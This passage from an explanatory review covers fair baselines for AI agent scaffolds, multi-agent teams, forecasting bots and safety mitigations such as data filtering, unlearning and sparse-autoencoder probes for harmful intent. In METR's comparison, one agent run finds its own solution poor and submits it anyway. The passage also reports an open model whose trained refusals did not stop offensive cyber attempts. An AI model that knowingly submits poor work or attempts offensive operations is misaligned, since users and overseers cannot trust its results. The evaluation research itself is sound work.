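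Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined the tables of nine published studies. The multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons that allow both tests, and in 53 of these the lead disappeared against several sampled answers. Most of the 53 leads were small enough to have been noise. The multi-agent systems averaged 4 points worse than baselines with several samples or a matched budget, but only about 1 point worse where the budgets were matched. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these averages may be too unfavourable to multi-agent systems in general.

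### Dividing the work

A team of agents may do better when its members can work on different parts of a task than when they all discuss one question with the same information. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, and a later version of the paper covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. On PlanCraft, which involves crafting objects in Minecraft, all four kinds of team scored lower than the single agent, by 39 to 70% in relative terms.

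Judging from the agents' logs, the difference seems to depend on whether the work can be usefully divided. One agent can research a company's regulatory filings while another reads the news, and the coordinator combines what they find. Crafting a wall in PlanCraft takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the materials, and craft the wall. The teams gave separate agents jobs such as checking an inventory that everyone could already see, and used up their budget on messages.

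The comparison matched the maximum number of steps, but the single agent stopped after an average of 7.2 turns while the centralised team took 27.7. Part of the gain on financial analysis may therefore come from doing more work. The study also had no voting baseline, since its independent team just joined the agents' answers together. The teams' losses on PlanCraft are harder to explain this way, because extra work should have helped them.

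Newer tests with tighter budget controls mostly favour the single agent. Tran and Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require combining several facts. Single agents matched or beat the teams across three model families. Tran and Kiela argue that passing information between agents can lose some of it but can't add any, so a team should catch up only when a single agent makes poor use of a long context or when the team has a larger budget. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic, using the same total number of calls to improve the prompts of each. On 134 household tasks, the team solved 76.9% and the single agent 75.4%, an insignificant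 difference, and the team with improved prompts needed 1.8 times as many calls per task.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built puzzles that required teamwork by giving each of five agents only part of the evidence. Debate solved 18% of them, compared with 1% for a vote at nearly the same cost, but guessing would have solved 25%. A single call given all the evidence solved 92.5%, so dividing evidence that fit into one prompt was a mistake.

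Jwalapuram and colleagues found stronger evidence for using a team of agents. They first tested six programs that design multi-agent systems automatically. A vote of five usually did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost, though the automatic systems gained significantly on very hard mathematics with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then created a task and designed a team for it by hand. The task was to search long tables of share prices for the date on which each of several investors reached a profit target. One agent extracted the prices for each investor, another did the calculations, and ordinary code assigned the work and compared the results. This team offered the best balance of accuracy and cost with every model tested except GPT-4o. Conditions were close to ideal because the same people designed the team and the task, but the result shows that a structure that fits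 the task can be worth its cost.

### When a second attempt is impossible

Retries can be an unfair baseline. An agent that has emailed the wrong customer or deleted the wrong file can't start over, and it often gets no signal that it made a mistake. In WebShop, the agent learned whether it had bought the right product and could start again if it hadn't, but real shoppers don't find out until the parcel arrives. If retries score 92% on such a test, no user could get that success rate in practice, and a scaffold that solves 70% of tasks on the first attempt may be far more useful.

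The comparison is most unfair when the scaffold's purpose is to check its own work. For example, a coding agent might write its own tests because the user supplied none. A retry baseline that stops when the benchmark's hidden tests pass is then given a checker that the agent has to produce. Both sides should get the same checker and the same number of fresh starts. The baselines in *AI Agents That Matter* met the first condition, since they used the same example tests as the agents.

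Even so, an agent that may act only once can often draft five plans first, vote on them, and carry out the winner, at a similar cost to using a planner and critic. If the drafts are too different to vote on, the fair baseline is a single agent with the same reasoning budget as the planner and critic.

Customer service is a task of this kind, because a conversation can't start again after a bad answer. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. They compared a single agent with a team made up of a coordinator who talked to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an adviser on company policy. The team could spend up to four times the single agent's 75th-percentile cost per conversation. It did worse than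 the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed technical checks, and about equally well in the other.

Kim and colleagues suggested that teams of agents help when a single agent solves less than about 45% of tasks. The single agent was clearly below that level in two of the 13 combinations, and the team scored 13 and 22 points lower than it did. Without a spending limit, the team at best matched the single agent, and it used 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens to do so.

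But this team's coordinator couldn't see the definitions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the coordinator's orders for changes exactly as written. When Yang and Shi let the coordinator see the definitions in a small trial, the share rose to 72%. They didn't repeat the main experiment with this change, so a team with a better-informed coordinator might do better. In one combination, changing the model that played the customer turned the tie into a 10-point lead for the team.

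## How much the scaffold adds and how much the model

An agent's benchmark score measures one model in one scaffold. Comparing the scaffold with plain retries at equal cost shows whether its design helps that model. It doesn't show whether another model would gain as much, or whether a newer model in a plain loop would do better still. Researchers have to test several models in several scaffolds to find that out.

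### Crossing models with scaffolds

The usual design is a grid in which every model attempts the same tasks in every scaffold, with the same tools and grading. Suppose two models each work in a plain loop, where the model acts, reads the result and acts again, and in a scaffold that adds a planner:

| | Plain loop | With planner | Gain from the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
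| Model B | 60% | 62% | 2 points |

The planner adds 6 points on average across the two models, and model B leads by 6 points on average across the two scaffolds. But the planner adds 8 points more for A than for B, a difference statisticians call an interaction. A leaderboard that listed A with the planner and B with the plain loop would show a tie, even though B scores higher than A in both scaffolds.

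An interaction is the difference between two gains, and it is harder to measure than their average because subtracting the gains adds up their errors, while averaging partly cancels them. On 500 tasks, each gain might have a standard error of 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error is 1.6 points for the average and 3.1 for the difference. Measuring the difference as precisely as the average would take four times as many tasks.

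Researchers often summarise a grid by how much of the variation in scores comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. These shares depend heavily on which models and scaffolds they choose. In the grid above, model and scaffold each account for 41% of the variation and the interaction for 18%. If a much weaker model replaces A and scores 20% in the plain loop and 30% with the planner, the planner still adds 10 points to one model and 2 to the other. But its share of the variation falls to less than 3%, because the models now differ much more.

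*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in two scaffolds on tasks from eight scientific fields, with more than 25,000 runs. The models' estimated reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation the analysis explained, and the scaffold for 1.5%. But the models ranged from a 2024 version of GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released more than a year later, while both scaffolds were simple loops. Comparing two similar scaffolds can't show how much a very different one would add.

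A second experiment in the study supports its conclusion better. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run, which is more help than most scaffolds provide. On a routine workflow, such as building a model to predict material properties, one or two steps raised the success rate. When agents had to identify an unknown substance from evidence, they improved only if given nearly the whole solution.

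### Tests in which elaborate scaffolds added little

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. Some readers doubted METR's results because companies had put far more work into their own coding tools. So in February 2026, METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex.

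To judge the differences, it resampled its results many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, close to a coin toss. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so the difference favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

The commercial tool was the more elaborate scaffold only in the Claude comparison. Codex is a simple loop with a long prompt and a better file-editing tool, while Triframe has more parts, so the GPT-5 result isn't evidence that simpler scaffolds do better. In METR's preliminary measurements of the missing combinations, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. If that holds up, the better scaffold depends on the model.

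Designing the commercial tools to work alongside a person may have hurt their performance. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code worked through a four-step plan, found at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A shortage of tokens was probably not the problem, since raising the Claude Code budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the time horizon.

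The test could still have missed a useful gain. METR did not try GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for coding. It doubted that this version would more than double the time horizon but did not rule out a smaller gain, and even 50% would matter to most developers. But earlier trials with other Claude and GPT models had not found major improvements either.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested five scaffold components: tool use, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, which asks the model to evaluate its own progress after each step. Liu ran all 32 combinations of these components being on or off with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Each combination was tested on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, and 100 from GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems.

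On HotpotQA, which scores the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one from 0 to 1, tool use alone averaged 0.233 over ten runs and the full set of five components averaged 0.177. On GSM8K, tool use with structured reasoning and reflection solved 43% of the problems, compared with 24% for the full set and 22% for tool use alone. A smaller scaffold beat the full set on both tests, but the smallest was not always the best.

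Liu emphasises that the best partial set matched or beat the full set in every setting. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the highest-scoring of 31 partial sets would usually beat the full set by luck even if all the sets were equally good. The HotpotQA result held up in repeated runs, though the lead shrank from 0.074 in the first run to an average of 0.056. The GSM8K result comes from a single run.

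Each component's average effect is more reliable because it uses all the combinations. Liu calculated Shapley values, which average a component's effect over every possible order of adding the five components. On HotpotQA, tool use added 0.177 and planning subtracted 0.029. Part of the tool-use figure is an artefact, because that component also contained the command for submitting an answer.

The full grid also shows that an ablation in one setting can mislead developers about a component's effect in another. Adding structured reasoning to tool use alone lowered the HotpotQA score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to a combination of tool use, planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254.

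The harm from extra components shrank with stronger models. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, tool use alone scored 0.369, tool use with reflection 0.441, and the full set of components 0.372, so adding reflection seemed to help. With Claude Haiku 4.5, tool use alone scored 0.396 and the full set 0.398. All agents had at most four steps per question, which leaves little for a planner or a memory to do.

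### Tests in which the scaffold made a large difference

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered his hypotheses in advance and tested five models with each of three scaffolds. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks such as finding facts on the web and reading files. He used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next. One scaffold was ReAct, another wrote a complete plan before carrying it out, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted every question three times.

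The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions. Some runs with Anthropic's models crashed because the company's software could not read an error code from its servers. One column counts all failed runs as wrong answers, and the other leaves out the runs that crashed for this reason.

| Model | Failed runs counted as wrong | Faulty runs left out |
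|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap between scaffolds is 28 points, for Opus 4.7, which scores 84% with planner, actor and rater and 56% in ReAct. The gap falls to 14 points if crashed runs count as failures. Leaving those runs out assumes that Opus would have done as well on them as on the rest. But runs that fetch many web pages have more chances to crash and probably involve harder questions, so the true gap may lie between 14 and 28 points. Even if the three scaffolds were equally good, noise would create a gap between the highest and lowest scores, so the 6-point gap for GPT-5.5 may be noise.

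ReAct also kept the standard software's web browser, while the other two scaffolds used a text editor and a search tool, usually the model provider's own. Any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the tools as well as the structure, as Starace acknowledges. For Opus, the two scaffolds with identical tools had almost the same estimated advantage over ReAct, so better tools could explain much of Opus's 28-point gain.

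Gemini 3.1 Pro provides cleaner evidence. With identical tools, it solved 86% of the harder questions when it wrote a complete plan first and 75% when it used a planner, actor and rater. The structure alone seems to account for the simpler design's 11-percentage-point lead.

Starace tested whether a scaffold's effect depends on the model. He compared a regression that gives each scaffold the same effect on all models with one that adds eight terms to let the effects differ. The second fits far better (p < 0.0001), whether or not the crashed runs are included. He had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. With the faulty runs left out, this was true on the easier questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap.

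Extra attempts don't explain these gains. On the harder questions, ReAct made an average of 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 8.8 for the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater and 6.4 for the one that planned first. ReAct also wrote the most text. However, Starace ran all the models with their reasoning mode off, and a separate planning step may help a model more when it can't reason before acting.

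In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for scaffold effects in existing results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports both accuracy and cost. Most of its benchmarks have results for a general scaffold and for one designed for that benchmark. In the most extreme cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving is worth about two years of progress.

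This figure compares the lowest cost of reaching a given accuracy in each scaffold, and the cheapest model may differ between the two. It also depends on the general scaffold, which requires the model to write Python code for every action, even a web search. Gundlach and colleagues note that the specialised scaffolds would have looked even better against a baseline without any tools. A better general scaffold would presumably reduce their advantage. The specialised scaffolds may also be overfitted to their benchmarks.

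On the leaderboard, scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did, after controlling for price and benchmark. This can be consistent with the 1.5% from the science tasks, because that study compared two similar loops, while the leaderboard compares scaffolds with very different tools. However, most of the leaderboard's scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate a scaffold's effect from the task's.

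Changing the scaffold can change models' ranking as well as their scores. On GAIA, two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their relative order when Gundlach and colleagues switched from one scaffold to the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the ranking stayed largely the same.

### Why the results differ

Liu and Starace both tested Claude Haiku 4.5. Liu's scaffolds hardly changed its score on HotpotQA, while its scores on GAIA with Starace's best and worst scaffolds were at least 20 points apart. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the tasks, the tools or the scaffolds. Liu mostly added paragraphs of instructions to a prompt for a task of at most four steps. Starace's scaffolds controlled which tools the model had, what it saw at each stage and when it stopped.

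Giving a model better access to its tools often has a large effect. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) credits the coding agent SWE-agent with first showing this. Its developers redesigned the commands a model uses to view and edit files, and the same model then solved substantially more of the software problems in SWE-bench. METR's comparison may have found so little difference because its own scaffolds already let the models run commands and edit files well enough, so Claude Code mostly added longer instructions and optional helpers.

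Whether a scaffold helps depends on the task. On ScienceAgentBench, where agents write programs to analyse scientific data, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made models cheaper to run and more accurate. A crash gives the model useful information, so another attempt has a good chance of fixing the program. On GAIA, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

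The benefit of a scaffold also varies between companies' models. In Starace's study, the planner, actor and rater scaffold beat ReAct by 19 to 28 points on the harder questions with Anthropic's three models, excluding faulty runs, but had no clear advantage with Gemini or GPT-5.5. Part of the reason may be that each provider's search tool works differently.

Training may explain some of the rest. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools, check their work and recover from errors. Telling such a model to plan probably adds little. A company can also train a model inside its own scaffold, and the model may then work best there. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this as a reason Claude models did exceptionally well with Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, though they say their data can't show it. METR found no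 such advantage with Opus 4.5, so if the effect exists, it doesn't carry over to all tasks.

### Forecasting tournaments for AI bots

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has run tournaments for AI bots since 2024. The questions concern events that haven't happened yet, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Developers may use any model and scaffold. Metaculus also enters dozens of its own bots, which run different models with the same prompt of about 30 lines. In general, each searches the internet, answers the prompt five times and submits an aggregate of the five forecasts. These bots serve as the baseline, and their best rank has slipped:

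| Tournament | Best baseline bot | Number of bots |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 4th | 55 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 6th | 44 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1st | 45 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 2nd | 96 |
| Fall 2025 | 14th | 134 |
| Spring 2026 | 18th | 173 |

OpenAI's o1 with the standard prompt won Metaculus's bot tournament in early 2025. In the next tournament, which had 348 questions, o3 with the same prompt came second. The baseline bot with GPT-4o, which had come 4th in 2024, fell to 82nd of 96 with almost the same prompt. Metaculus concluded that the choice of model mattered most and that scaffolding added only marginal gains.

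But these tournaments did not test every combination of model and scaffold. Most competitors avoided o1 and o3 because of their cost, so the results mainly compared a new model in a plain scaffold with older models in elaborate ones. Wilson and Bash, who analysed the first tournament of 2025 for Metaculus, could not say whether a good scaffold would have improved o1.

According to Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, a hobbyist's bot came 8th using only an older model, GPT-4o, and its smaller version. The baseline bot with GPT-4o came 44th of 45. This is a single bot, but its result suggests that scaffolding already mattered in early 2025 and that the newer models mattered more.

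By Fall 2025, nearly everyone had switched to the best available models, including 34 of the 39 developers who answered a survey. Metaculus found that scaffolding then made a much larger difference. The tournaments measure accuracy with a peer score, which compares the probability a bot gave to the actual outcome with the geometric mean of what the others gave:

peer score = 100 × ln(bot's probability ÷ others' geometric mean)

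In a synthesis published in May 2026, Metaculus reports that the five best scaffolded bots of Fall 2025 beat a baseline bot without their scaffolding by 5 to 11 points per question. For scale, a bot scores 9.5 points if it gave 66% to something that happened when the others' mean was 60%. The baseline improves by about 0.9 points a month as new models appear, so Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding adds as much as about nine months of model progress. The five bots and the baseline all ran GPT-5, which makes this a fairer test than the earlier ones. The estimate is probably somewhat too high, because choosing the five best bots after the tournament also selects for luck.

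The Spring 2026 tournament had 297 scored questions, and the best baseline bot, which used GPT-5.1, came 18th. Ranks are hard to compare across tournaments when the field grows and many of the bots belong to the organiser, so the share of outside entrants that beat the best baseline bot is more informative. That share rose from about 2% (1 of 54) in the second quarter of 2025 to about 15% (17 of 111) in Spring 2026.

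Besides better scaffolds, outside developers had the advantage that they could update their bots during the tournament, while the baseline bots stayed the same. Nine of the ten highest-ranked outside developers who answered a survey used GPT-5.4, which is newer than any model Metaculus reports among its leading baseline bots. It is unclear how much this helped, since newer models did not always score higher. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort but higher without it.

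Nobody knows which parts of the scaffolds were responsible. In the Fall 2025 survey, bots that used more research sources tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.42). Among prizewinners, bots that capped extreme predictions (0.48) or calculated how often similar events had happened in the past (0.38) also tended to score higher. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* repeated the analysis for Spring 2026 with 42 bots and found correlations of 0.19, −0.03 and 0.02, respectively. The samples differ, since the last two Fall figures cover only winners, but the advice to cap predictions now has little support. Of the 33 features in the Spring survey, using GPT-5.4 had the strongest link to performance, but no feature's link was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

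Metaculus has also varied one part of its own bots at a time. In Spring 2026, eleven bots used the same model and prompt but different search setups, and any differences in their scores could have been chance. More reasoning had a clearer effect, as the bot that let its model reason for longer scored higher in all eight pairs. For GPT-5.1 the difference was almost 7 points, comparable to the gain from the best scaffolds of Fall 2025.

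Prompts can also overfit. An automatically optimised prompt for GPT-4.1 beat the standard one when Metaculus judged both by how closely their forecasts matched the website's crowd forecast. But the optimised prompt did worse on about 350 live questions in Fall 2025, averaging 2.8 points compared with 4.7 for the standard prompt.

Teams of the best bots have nearly caught up with teams of professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professionals by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports a gap of 1.25 points in Spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer, neither statistically significant. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament did worse, trailing the professionals by 12 points. Models and scaffolds both changed between 2025 and 2026, so the trend doesn't show how much each contributed.

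The change after mid-2025 resembles what happened at the M4 forecasting competition. In both cases, simple methods had done well in earlier rounds before a minority of complex ones beat them. M4's winner built on exponential smoothing, and the successful bots of Fall 2025 similarly built on the strongest simple method available, a frontier model with a plain prompt. Many earlier bots had instead put elaborate scaffolds around weaker models.

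Comb, the main benchmark in the M4 competition, is a fixed formula, while the baseline bot improves whenever a company releases a better model. If the baseline keeps gaining 0.9 points a month, a scaffold that adds 8 points but keeps its old model will lose its lead in about nine months.

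## Testing claims that a safety mitigation works

As with a scaffold, the first baseline for a safety mitigation is the same model without the mitigation. This comparison shows whether the mitigation changes anything, but not whether something simpler would have done as well or whether the model has merely become less useful.

Suppose a company trains a chatbot to stop helping people break into computers. It tests several versions on harmful requests and on harmless questions about computer security:

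| Version | Harmful requests answered | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 95% |
| Random refusal of half of all requests | 30% | 48% |
| One-line instruction not to help with break-ins | 25% | 93% |
| Keyword filter | 20% | 80% |
| Safety training | 15% | 92% |

Safety training cuts harmful answers by 45 percentage points. The one-line instruction cuts them by 35 points, 78% as much, with almost no effort. The filter cuts them by 40 points but also blocks many harmless questions. The company can loosen the filter, so the fair comparison is with a filter that also answers 92% of the harmless questions. Random refusal, the null baseline, halves the number of harmful answers without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

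If the mitigation is meant to remove a dangerous skill, the company also has to check for a general loss of ability. A model that has become worse at all programming will also be worse at hacking. A useful baseline is a weaker model without the mitigation that has the same general programming score as the mitigated model. If its hacking score is just as low, the mitigation has not reduced hacking ability any more than a general loss of programming ability would.

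### Three baselines for one model

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights (its fitted parameters) anyone can download. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

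| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the data cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |

The released model is 9.5 points weaker at hacking than the version without the data cuts, but almost 48 points stronger than its predecessor. The new training would have added 57 points without the cuts, so they removed about a sixth of the gain.

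The right baseline for measuring the mitigation's effect is K3.1 Pro without the cuts. A comparison with its predecessor, K3, shows how Moonshot's open models have changed, but it can't isolate the mitigation, because K3.1 Pro also had much more post-training and improved in every domain (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). A comparison with DeepSeek's model shows that the release adds little to what anyone could already download. This comparison is closest to Moonshot's own argument. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company doesn't want open models to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

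The test may also have had as few as 21 tasks, the smallest number that could produce all four percentages (with 19, 18, 17 and 7 solved). If so, the model solved two fewer tasks with the mitigation, a difference that could easily be chance. Its ten-task lead over K3 would be much harder to explain by chance.

Moonshot removed the security data from two later stages of K3's training and kept the general coding tasks. Maier calls the comparison between the two versions rare and worth having, but considers the reduction in hacking ability modest. A small effect is not surprising, because K3 had already gone through its original training and hacking draws on general programming skill. Scores for both versions on ordinary programming would show whether the cuts affected hacking in particular.

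Instructions or filters would not have been a realistic alternative, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Trained refusals had not been enough either. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations in their evaluations.

### Steering and monitoring from the inside

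A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites these numbers as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many features seem to correspond to recognisable ideas, so researchers hoped to use them for safety, for example by monitoring or weakening a feature that represents harmful intent.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods, using 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. In the steering test, each method had to make the model write about a concept while still answering the user's request. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it answered the request and how fluent it was. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. Asking for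 the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.89, while sparse autoencoders averaged about 0.17. Another simple method, which scored about 0.24, takes the model's average activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and adds the difference to the model's activations.

The second test was to detect whether a text contained the concept. Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The difference of averages scored about 0.94, a classifier that only counted words 0.91, and the autoencoders 0.70. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the autoencoder feature, its score rose to about 0.92, so most of the detection failure came from choosing the wrong feature. Choosing features this way did not improve steering, however.

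In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions that should favour sparse autoencoders. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, on 113 datasets. Some tests had few examples, wrong labels, classes of very unequal size, or new data that differed from the training data. Autoencoder probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but a practitioner can't know in advance which ones. The researchers therefore used validation data to pick a method for each dataset, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. Including them brought no consistent improvement. Simple methods also did about as well as autoencoders at finding faulty labels and misleading correlations, two tasks where autoencoders had at first seemed useful.

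In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, did almost perfectly. Probes that used a few autoencoder features could fit the training data but did clearly worse on the new kinds of prompt. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team moved most of its effort to other work, though it did not call autoencoders useless.

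Defenders of SAEs replied that the tests had used the method badly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that influence the output. Keeping only features with a strong influence on the output made steering two to three times as effective, which is about as effective as methods trained on labelled examples. This time the complex method had been run carelessly, rather than the baseline. But even three times the *AxBench* average would be about 0.5, well below the score for prompting.

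*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) accepts the negative results but limits them to concepts that are already known. Before anyone can train a linear probe for harmful intent, someone has to think of harmful intent and label examples of it. An autoencoder might reveal a problem that nobody was looking for, and neither a prompt nor a probe is a baseline for that.

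### Removing knowledge or hiding it

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge. A common test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. RMU, an unlearning method introduced with WMDP, cut the accuracy of a small model called Zephyr on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. Average accuracy on general knowledge questions fell only from 58% to 57%. That rules out a large general loss of ability, but accuracy fell substantially in related subjects within that average, on ordinary questions about virology and computer security.

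*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) tested methods that need much less compute than retraining a model to unlearn information. The researchers told the model in its prompt not to reveal the information, or filtered its input or output. On WMDP and two other unlearning tests, the results were comparable to those of retraining. A filter leaves the knowledge in the model, and the tests could not distinguish this from removing it, so the researchers did not conclude that a filter is as good as unlearning.

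Whether the difference matters depends on who controls the model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can keep the filter in place, so unlearning is worthwhile only if it works better than the filter. If the model's weights are public, users can remove the filter, so unlearning has to work by itself.

In a later paper, *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker and colleagues made small, harmless changes to popular tests. The changed tests showed that some supposedly forgotten information was still accessible, and that some methods had damaged other knowledge more than the original tests indicated. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) describes the opposite error. Some tests supply so much information that they may reteach the model the answer, so the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the model never forgot it.

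A model that never had the knowledge is a good baseline for both problems. If it passes the same test after the same help, the test itself is supplying the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models for *Deep Ignorance* by filtering texts related to biological threats out of the data before training. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to train the knowledge back in, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after training. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt.

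Leaving out the data is simpler than unlearning, but unlike most simple baselines, it takes more compute than the complex method because it requires training a model from the start. Moonshot made its cuts later, when the model had already learned from the rest of its data, so *Deep Ignorance* doesn't show that they will be as durable.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some safety scores improve whenever models get better at everything. For these, the baseline to beat is a bigger model without any special safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the word "safetywashing" for presenting such general progress as progress in safety, and their paper *Safetywashing* proposes a way to detect it:

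1. Test dozens of models on a range of capability benchmarks.
2. Combine the results into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between models as possible (the first principal component).
3. Calculate how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models follows this capability score.

The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, but much weaker for some tests of bias. On WMDP, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more.

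Suppose that existing models that score 10 points higher on capability tend to score 8 points higher on a truthfulness test. A company releases a model that has gained 5 points in capability and 6 in truthfulness, and credits its new safety training for the truthfulness gain. Capability alone predicts 4 of the 6 points, leaving about 2 that the training might explain. Those 2 could also have other causes, because models with equal capability differ in truthfulness for many reasons. Comparing versions of the same model trained with and without the safety method would be a better test.

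A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. Someone who relies on a chatbot's answers benefits from fewer errors, whether the improvement comes from scale or from safety research. The correlation matters when a researcher claims credit for a method or a company decides what to fund. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also be unrelated to capability.

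The reliability of a benchmark score needs its own check. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) estimated how consistently an average over four safety benchmarks would separate six models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. An average whose reliability is this uncertain is a poor basis for deciding whether to release a model.

### When the form of the test changes the score

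A mitigation can also appear to work because the test changed along with the model. In the main part of his study, Gringras scored 60,112 answers from the six models (Starace cites an earlier count of 62,808). The benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered both directly and in three scaffolds. These were the plain ReAct loop, a multi-agent scaffold, and "map-reduce", which splits a question into parts for several copies of the model and combines their answers.

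ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had preregistered as equivalent to no change. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, probably because it usually dropped the answer options when it split a multiple-choice question. The copies of the model then answered an open question, and a final step had to convert their replies into a choice. The lower score therefore likely has little to do with the model's values.

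In a separate experiment, Gringras asked the same questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the measured safety score by 4.8 points on the bias test and 19.6 on the sycophancy test. One model's score on the bias test rose from 90% to 99%. The two formats also needed different scoring. A program extracted the chosen option from multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open replies. The gap therefore reflects the whole test procedure, not a safer model. A developer who tested the original model with answer options and the mitigated model without them could report a large gain from a mitigation that does nothing.

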